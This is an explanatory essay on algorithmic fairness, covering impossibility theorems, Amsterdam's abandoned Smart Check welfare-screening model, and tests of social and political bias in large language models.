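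A single fairness criterion can increase error even when it conflicts with no other criterion. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves that if even the best possible rule has a certain error rate for one group, equalising error across groups makes the overall error at least that high. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 20% for one group and 5% for another. Equalising them raises the second group's error to at least 20% without reducing the first group's. Than also argues that limited data cause disparities even where a perfect rule exists, but the bound behind this claim is weaker than it sounds, because equal errors would also satisfy it. In the worst case, the expected ratio between the groups' errors is at least a quarter, and equal errors have a ratio of 1.

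### When people respond to the rule

All of these results take base rates as given. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) consider cases where people know how an institution will judge them and can change their behavior.

Suppose a tax office clears 80% of people who comply with the rules and 30% of people who don't. Complying raises the chance of being cleared by 50 points. If being cleared is worth $1,000, complying pays for anyone whom it costs less than $500. The base rate of compliance is therefore

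H(r × (TPR − FPR)),

where r is the value of being cleared, TPR and FPR are the shares of compliant and non-compliant people whom the office clears, and H(c) is the share of the group whose cost of complying is at most c.

The office can first equalise its error rates and then adjust r for each group until equal shares comply. Base rates are then equal, and a clearance means the same thing in both groups. Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible in their model. Their result doesn't refute the theorems, which make an exception for equal base rates.

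The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different people. If complying costs everyone in group B $100 more than it costs people in group A, being cleared has to be worth $200 more to people in B. The office might have to fine them $1,200 where it fines others $1,000. Penn and Patty show that unequal stakes are unavoidable whenever one group faces higher costs across the board. When the groups' costs overlap in a more complicated way, equal stakes can be enough, but the outcome isn't always good. In one of their examples, a strong incentive raises compliance to 84% in both groups. In another, the only equal stakes that work punish compliance, which falls to 16% in both.

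The model suits taxes, regulation and eligibility for benefits. It doesn't suit medical diagnoses or past convictions, which no incentive can change.

### Recorded outcomes and real ones

The theorems apply to whatever outcome is in the records. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the data an institution has from what it would like to know but can't observe. A court would like to know who will commit a crime, but its records show who was arrested. Any claim that its decisions are fair relies on an assumption about how arrests and crimes are related.

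They describe two such assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the data match reality with very little distortion. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are the same underneath, and differences between them in the data come from how the data arose. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) calls these the two extreme cases. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that they contradict each other whenever recorded outcomes differ between groups.

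Suppose 40% of each group will commit a crime, and police arrest 75% of the offenders in group A and 50% in group B. The recorded base rates will then be 30% and 20%. Someone who trusts the records will think the theorems apply and the court faces a hard choice. Someone who thinks the groups offend at the same rate will think the theorems pose no obstacle to a tool that predicts crime, but will object to a tool calibrated for arrests, because it gives group A higher scores for the same conduct. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) similarly argues that longer sentences for one group would be hard to justify if they resulted only from biased arrests.

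Arrest records can't show which person is right. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the framework and notes that it defines structural bias by comparing the data with something unknowable. But other evidence can narrow the question. Surveys of crime victims don't depend on who was arrested, so they provide a second measure of crime, just as cystatin C gave doctors a second way to estimate kidney function. Some of a recorded gap may also be real and some due to policing.

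The choice of what to predict can greatly affect who is selected. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recount a 2019 *Science* study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the figure would have been 46.5% if selection had followed need more closely.

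This disparity arose because the developers chose a convenient target, not because a theorem made it unavoidable. An audit that checked predictions against costs could have approved the tool. The theorems still matter once the target is corrected. If Black patients are sicker on average, base rates of need differ too, and the same conflicts between criteria will arise for any tool that predicts need imperfectly.

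### "No system can be unbiased"

To conclude from the theorems that every system is biased, one must also assume that violating any one of the criteria makes a system biased. That assumption isn't mathematical, and Hedden rejects it for nearly all of the criteria.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that outside the special cases people can always raise "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias" against a set of scores. Some of these criticisms have good answers. Their example is a test for a disease that more women than men carry. Unless the test is perfect, its estimates will be skewed for at least one sex, or they will be higher on average for healthy people of one sex than the other, or for carriers of one sex than the other. Few patients would conclude from this that every medical test must be biased.

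Someone who accepts the premise can still compare systems. The lender that left out sensitive information treated reliable payers in both groups worse than the lender that equalised their chances. If both lenders are biased in some sense, it still matters which one people have to deal with.

### "Fairness is a matter of choice"

The theorems don't determine which fairness criterion to meet, so someone has to choose. Some choices may still be better than others, just as some sites for a hospital are better than others even when a city can afford to build only one.

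Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, think developers should take all the criteria into account instead of looking for a single right one. They draw on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that genuine values can conflict without any of them being false. They distinguish this view, pluralism, from the relativist view that all values are equally valid.

They are right that a conflict between two criteria doesn't discredit either, but their case for keeping every criterion is weaker. They assume that each one expresses the moral outlook of some person or group, when a statistic may be popular only because it is easy to calculate. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures favoured rewards in proportion to contribution, and people from collectivist cultures favoured equality and need. None of these principles corresponds neatly to calibration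 or to equal error rates. They also argue that training a model on conflicting goals makes it more robust. One of their main pieces of evidence is a model that labelled objects in images while estimating depth, and we can infer little from it about goals such as equal false positive rates. A developer who tracks every criterion also still has to decide which gaps to accept.

### "Fairness is relative"

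The theorems are independent of the fact that people in different societies disagree about fairness, though the two are sometimes mentioned together. The proofs don't depend on what anyone believes. Even if everyone in the world agreed that fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates, those requirements would still conflict.

The disagreement between societies doesn't depend on the theorems either. The theorems apply to predictions about groups with different base rates. When people in Norway and China judged whether a lottery winner should keep $6, they weren't predicting anything and there were no base rates.

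Relativism wouldn't resolve the conflict, because a single society can accept both calibration and equal error rates. A relativist can say that each standard is right relative to a different society, but a society that accepts both can't meet both, and its courts can't work out what to do from the fact that both are correct relative to it.

The theorems do rule out believing both that fairness always requires meeting both criteria exactly and that a fair decision is always possible. Someone who held these two views could stop requiring one of the criteria, as Hedden and Long do, or could treat the criteria as goals to weigh against each other. Someone who keeps both criteria as strict requirements has to accept that a court may sometimes wrong somebody whatever it does. Choosing among these responses takes moral argument.

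In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting method that combines people's rankings into a group ranking can always meet a few modest conditions, such as preferring an option that everyone prefers and not letting one person dictate the result. Few people concluded that elections are pointless. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) likens the conflicts between fairness criteria to Arrow's result, and notes that economists who study fair allocation avoid that result by relaxing a condition that limits what information the method may use. But Arrow's problem arises because people want different things, and it disappears if they all have the same ranking. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates remains even when everyone agrees.

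### Letting the context decide

Contextualists such as Miller think that different principles suit different situations, so they might hope to avoid the conflict. If fairness requires one criterion in sentencing and another in lending, no institution has to meet both.

This works in some cases. Bell and colleagues describe a school that offers tutoring to pupils who are at risk of failing. It wants to offer places to the same share of privileged and underprivileged pupils, and to miss the same share of at-risk pupils in each group. Suppose each group has 100 pupils, and 40 of the underprivileged pupils and 20 of the privileged pupils are at risk. The school can offer 40 places to each group and reach 30 of the at-risk underprivileged pupils and 15 of the at-risk privileged pupils, which is 75% of each. The offers are then much less accurate for privileged pupils, because only 15 of their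 40 places go to someone at risk, compared with 30 of 40 for underprivileged pupils. But a pupil who gets tutoring without needing it loses little, so the school has no strong reason to care about the criteria it fails to meet.

At a bail hearing, by contrast, the judge has a reason to want a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, and defendants who would stay out of trouble have a reason to want the same chance of release whatever their race. Both reasons arise in the same context, and describing that context in more detail doesn't remove either of them. A contextualist can still say that one should take priority, but would have to argue for it on the merits, as everyone else does.

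## What happened when Amsterdam chose one definition for a welfare model?

Amsterdam's city government wrote down a single fairness criterion for Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, and then tested the model against that criterion. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it the same year.

In a national scandal over childcare benefits, Dutch authorities used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to do better by consulting academics, the consulting firm Deloitte and welfare recipients. The city also gave its code to the investigative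 newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and ran Lighthouse's tests on data that privacy law barred the city from sharing.

### Fifteen features and a cut-off of 0.56

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to a city policy adviser, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find more of the applications with real errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep people from going into debt by having to repay excess benefits, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

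The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features, such as postcode, that could stand in for them. The model turned the features into a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56, but the flag was only advice. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

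The developers trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two problems with this data. First, the target was whether staff had labelled a case "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had applied the label more readily to one group, the model would learn to do the same. Second, more than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

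### Wrong flags as a share of the whole group

The city chose to equalise what Lighthouse calls the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The false positive rate divides the same number by only those who did not warrant investigation. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted groups to carry that burden equally. They also considered equalising the share of flags that are wrong, but thought this measure reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

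Lighthouse published these figures for the city's original model:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Group that looks wronged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The base rates follow from the second and third rows. Dividing 17.68 by 43.88 gives 0.403, so about 40% of the non-Dutch group did not warrant investigation and about 60% did. The same calculation for the Dutch group gives a base rate of about 47%.

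Lighthouse does not say which dataset these figures come from. The base rates are high enough to fit the past investigations that the city used for training and testing. But 17.68% is 1.29 times 13.70%, close to the 30% difference that Lighthouse reports for a later trial on newer applications. If the figures come from past investigations, they cover only people whom caseworkers had already picked out, and the gap in base rates may not exist among applicants in general. The city later found that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than others, which could by itself lower the base rate among the Dutch people they investigated.

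The city's measure is related to the others by two identities, where p is the base rate:

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

false positive share = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

The first identity means that two groups with different base rates can't have both equal false positive shares and equal false positive rates, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.70% to match the Dutch one, the non-Dutch false positive rate would have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who didn't warrant investigation would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position. This gap remains because the city's definition equalizes wrong flags as a share of everyone in each group, including people who do warrant investigation and so can't be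 wrongly flagged.

The measure does have a practical advantage, because officials can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also have to find out how many unflagged applications were in order.

### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022 the team ran Smart Check on applications from the previous year, and investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The city's guide, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), says that models often become biased by using sensitive information such as age or gender, but Smart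 Check produced these gaps without using age, gender or nationality.

The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which means making some cases count more than others. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula. Each case's weight is the share of cases that would have the same group and label if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share that actually do. Suppose the data cover 100 non-Western people, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 Western people, 40 of them with that label. If nationality and label were unrelated, 50 people in each group would have the label.

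| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 |

Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four kinds of case in the same directions. A model trained this way learns as if the base rates were equal, which pushes it towards flagging the same share of each group. The city had adopted a different criterion, although moving towards equal shares can also shrink the gap in wrong flags.

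Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighting on simulated data and found that much of the apparent gain in fairness came from worse results for one group. When the group with the higher base rate was a minority, reweighting raised its false negative rate by 6 percentage points. These extra missed cases accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in equality. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed. Their main concern was health care, where a missed case can be fatal. In Amsterdam, someone whose case is missed avoids an investigation but may end up with a debt later.

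The correction worked on the city's own measure, with Western and non-Western applicants now having almost the same share of wrong flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they were now at a greater disadvantage. The city had not checked for this, and later said its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

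### The 2023 pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the exact months), the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. The disparities reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than caseworkers' flags.

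*The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, calls the model "both biased and ineffective". The city's account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. This makes both sides' comparisons with caseworkers less certain.

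It may be fair to call the bias results "inconclusive." Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged about 98 of the 800 women. Even if the model treated men and women the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, the same 22% gap would be much harder to attribute to chance.

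In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain it had prevented unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### How much the theorems explain

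The theorems help explain the trade-off that followed the reweighting. If the base rates were 60% and 47%, the city could not have equalised both the false positive shares and the false positive rates. By the second identity, it could have equalised both the false positive shares and the reliability of flags only by flagging the same share of each group.

But the theorems can't explain why a different group came out worse in the pilot. They describe conflicts between different measures, and the city used the same measure throughout.

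The cut-off of 0.56 probably explains much of the excess flags. About half the cases in the training data warranted investigation, which is odds of about 1 to 1. If only 7% of new applicants did, their odds would be about 0.075 to 1. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. If the new applicants were otherwise similar, someone with that score would have odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.095, which is a risk of only 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% risk, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. Lighthouse also thinks the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it, but finds the reversal harder to explain.

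One possible cause is a change in the applicants. The team chose its weights to offset a gap in older data. Suppose those weights cut the wrongly flagged share of non-Dutch applicants by 4 percentage points, just enough to close that gap. If new applicants would have had no gap without the correction, the same weights would make the wrongly flagged share 4 points higher for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants.

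The labels are another possible cause. A flag counts as wrong only if an employee decided that the application was in order. If the employees who checked flags in the pilot judged applications differently from those who labelled the training data, the gap could change even if the model and the applicants stayed the same. Chance may also have contributed. The published results don't separate these causes, and the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data when it reran parts of the analysis for Lighthouse.

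### Does reducing one gap always widen another?

The impossibility theorems show that certain gaps between groups can't all be zero, but a model that starts with large gaps may be able to reduce every one of them. The theorems therefore don't imply Lighthouse's claim that, when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates "will invariably result in greater bias" in the reliability of flags, the share flagged or both. They also don't imply its more general claim that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

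Lighthouse's figures can be used to test this with two hypothetical changes. In the first, the city ignores a randomly chosen 22.5% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. In the second, a better model makes half as many mistakes of each kind in each group. The table gives the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

| | Original model | Lottery | Half the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
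| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| Share of unflagged people who warranted investigation | 11.9 | 14.9 | 5.8 |

The lottery is a counterexample to the first claim. It more than halves the gap in false positive rates and shrinks the gap in flagging, without changing how reliable the flags are. It also widens the gap in the last row, and it would be a bad policy because it discards correct flags and treats people differently by nationality. The better model is a counterexample to the general claim, because it shrinks all five gaps.

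Trade-offs become harder to avoid once developers have made a model as accurate as their data allows. Amsterdam's model, trained on 3,400 cases with subjective labels, may have been well short of that point. No theorem requires a correction for nationality to harm parents, though Lighthouse also describes the worse result for them as unavoidable. The correction could have helped parents, depending on which ones it affected.

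### Objections to the whole project

Some critics would have opposed Smart Check even if every gap had been zero. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of welfare recipients and advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected to some of the model's features, including age, which the developers then removed. It also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data for the model was disproportionate. The city could reply that caseworkers already checked every application, and that the model was also meant to find honest mistakes. But the Participation Council also complained that the city was using algorithms on its residents without democratic control, and neither reply addresses that. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, learned of the project only after years of development, in the month the pilot was due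 to begin.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He later told the city that it had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He also questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International now wants a ban on all government use of risk-profiling algorithms, citing how little evidence there is that they work, as van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026).

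A month before the project ended, the city's executive had rejected a ban in a letter to the local audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The executive argued that well-designed algorithms can be more objective than caseworkers, and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect. Smart Check gives little support to the first argument. It gives some to the second, because the city measured its caseworkers' bias only because it needed a baseline for the model.

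Stopping the project returned the screening to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that many of de Zwart's objections apply to the caseworkers too. The certainty that Groot Wassink required would be just as hard to show for their decisions. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. By June 2025 the city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and postponed it several times.

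De Zwart suggested a different use for the technology, which was to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

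## What counts as bias in a language model?

Smart Check made one kind of prediction about one kind of applicant, so Amsterdam could count its wrong flags. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text in reply to whatever a user types. It might draft a condolence letter, summarise a CV or explain an election. Most of these answers aren't a yes or a no, and no later record shows which were correct, so they often can't be sorted into a four-cell table.

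Researchers often test LLMs for bias by changing a detail in a prompt, such as "he" to "she", and checking whether the answer changes. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that passing such tests wouldn't make a model fair. Even in ordinary classification, few people think equal selection rates across groups are enough for fairness. The paper therefore examines whether stricter definitions from earlier research could apply to LLMs.

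### Why the older definitions don't carry over

The simplest definition, fairness through unawareness, requires a system to ignore attributes such as gender. A lender can delete the gender column from its records, but LLMs learn from ordinary text, which is full of clues to gender, nationality and religion. LLMs can guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Removing the clues would also damage the text. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, readers can't work out that she went to Brazil.

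Group criteria, such as equal error rates, need a population in which to measure the rates. Suppose a model that screens CVs wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants with an unbroken work history and 30% of those with a gap. In a city where a quarter of both qualified men and qualified women have gaps, it wrongly rejects 15% of each group. In another city, where half of the qualified women and a quarter of the qualified men have gaps, it wrongly rejects 20% of the women and 15% of the men. Developers can check a court's risk tool where the court will use it, but an LLM has users almost everywhere, and its training text isn't a sample of any definite population.

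Individual fairness, or treating similar people similarly, limits the difference between the outputs for two people, x and y, to a fixed multiple L of the difference between the people:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L × d(x, y).

For loans, d might compare incomes and debts. A model that also edits poems and explains symptoms would need a different d for each task, and nobody knows how to choose them all.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same output if they had belonged to another group. Swapping the name in a prompt doesn't test this, because an applicant who had been a man instead of a woman might have had a different career and written a different prompt. To test it, developers would need to know how gender affects the relevant facts in every task, which is hard even for a single task.

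Another approach, fair representations, removes information about the sensitive attribute from the model's internal encoding of its data and keeps the rest. Early researchers tried something similar with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The embeddings encoded "computer programmer" as male and "homemaker" as female. Subtracting the gender component mostly hid the bias instead of removing it, because stereotyped words stayed close to one another. Even complete removal would suit only some tasks, since a lender shouldn't consider gender but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant.

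Fairness in search engines also includes fairness to the people who produce content, which usually means giving them equitable exposure. A chatbot that recommends coffee shops in San Francisco can meet or fail this standard much as a search engine can. But if a user asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot may answer from several websites without sending the user to any of them. None of the producers then gets any exposure, so the chatbot would pass a test of equal exposure.

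Finally, two systems that are each fair can be unfair when combined. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. One model approves the CVs of 50 men and 50 women, and another approves the written answers of 50 men and 50 women. The employer interviews only applicants who pass both stages. If the same 50 women pass both but only 25 men do, twice as many women as men get interviews, even though each model approves men and women at the same rate. Many AI products combine models in this way. For example, one model may write the instructions that another uses to draw a picture.

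Despite the paper's title, this is a practical argument, not a theorem like those about classification. Anthis and colleagues cite some proofs, including one that no useful model can be fair for every population it might be applied to. But they acknowledge that their own claims "were not developed mathematically" and that new definitions might avoid the problems. They also go too far in saying that several group criteria can't all be met in practice, even approximately, since Bell and colleagues found many approximate solutions for groups with similar base rates.

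The argument is strongest against certifying an LLM as fair for all purposes. A hospital can still test whether a model summarises men's and women's records equally well. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing in specific contexts like this and want developers to share data on real use so that outsiders can write realistic tests.

### When groups should get different answers

In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew controversy for varying people's race and gender in historical images, including pictures of racially diverse Nazis. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) attribute such errors to treating every distinction between groups as unfair. They argue that some distinctions are correct. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not to women. They call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness.

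Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 were based on treating groups identically. They then built eight new benchmarks, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and doesn't in the other half.

Four benchmarks concern facts or law. One question asks what a clothes shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear. It could refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religion. The other four benchmarks concern values. One of their questions asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a white American.

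Wang and colleagues use two scores. The first, DiffAware, is the share of the 1,000 questions with a real difference on which the model picks the right group. The second, CtxtAware, checks that the model doesn't distinguish between groups everywhere:

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where there should be none).

Suppose a model correctly picks a group on 600 of 1,000 questions and wrongly picks one on 200 of the other 1,000. It scores 600 / 1,000 = 0.6 on DiffAware and 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores about a third on each.

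Tests in late 2024 covered ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores.

Wang and colleagues instructed three of the larger models to avoid bias, though they didn't train any models to ignore group differences. They tried four prompts, including one stating that considering any protected characteristic was illegal. The prompts lowered DiffAware in almost every case, particularly on questions about values. The main exception was a benchmark about asylum claims, perhaps because the prompts made models more likely to grant asylum to one group instead of denying it to both. The prompts also made models retract correct answers. A model that had correctly identified an occupation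 in which women were overrepresented would answer that neither sex was.

Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. A general instruction can change how often a model distinguishes between groups, but it doesn't specify when a distinction is appropriate.

The factual results are harder to dismiss, because a model that gets employment figures wrong is mistaken on any view of fairness. The results about values depend on contestable answers. One benchmark rests on the premise that a false assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype, and another includes questions about whether an occupation should make a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans. Someone who rejects affirmative action would mark some of those answers differently. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purposes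 instead of averaging all eight. The legal questions also reflect US law at the end of 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

### Two companies' tests of political bias

If bias is departure from a norm, as Kelly holds, then anyone who measures political bias must first decide how a model should answer political questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from a norm of objectivity and lists five ways to depart from it:

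- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. Another LLM, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The worst-case scores were 0.138 for the older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score 0. Angry liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

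OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show political bias. That is a share of all answers, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1% of answers were political, nearly 1% of those could be biased without exceeding OpenAI's figure. The company chose the standard, wrote the example answers and used one of its own models as the grader.

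Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers instead of grading each one alone. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposing political sides, such as requests to defend the Democrats' health policy and the Republicans'. A model counts as even-handed if its two answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Anthropic separately measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

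| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The top four are too close to rank. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers, but it refused 5% of requests, while Grok 4 refused almost none. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their developers' standing instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It notes that such instructions can noticeably affect the results.

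Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and its verdicts on even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. High agreement shows that the two models grade consistently, but they could still share a slant. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, one difference between the two models was that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

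Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that the more aspects of even-handedness a test includes, the fewer models will pass. Smola and Smola proved something similar about long lists of fairness criteria. Anthropic has kept its test of even-handedness, and one of its later model reports lists it beside a test for social stereotypes.

Other researchers ask users whether a model's answers seem biased. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular LLMs, and that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral. This method avoids relying on a developer's idea of objectivity. But users disagree about where the political centre is, and an accurate answer may seem slanted to someone who has the facts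 wrong.

### The US government's neutrality rule

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

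The order contains no test or score. Its rule for developers depends on what they intended and disclosed, while OpenAI and Anthropic measure only what the model writes. A model with an unintended slant, perhaps picked up from the training text, could therefore fail both companies' tests without its developer breaking the rule.

The order's example of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images, which closely matches the Gemini episode. Wang and colleagues would agree that this was a mistake. But the order also counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, and some of the benchmark answers that Wang and colleagues consider correct rely on such ideas. So people can agree that Gemini's pictures were wrong and still disagree about which standard the pictures violated.

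In December 2025 the White House budget director told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to ask sellers for basic documents, including a summary of the model, and for a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests. The guidance gives pairs of political prompts, Anthropic's method, as an example of such a test, but sets no passing score. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting sellers evaluate themselves. ACT (2026), an industry group, worried that its principles were so vague that officials could use them to end contracts arbitrarily.

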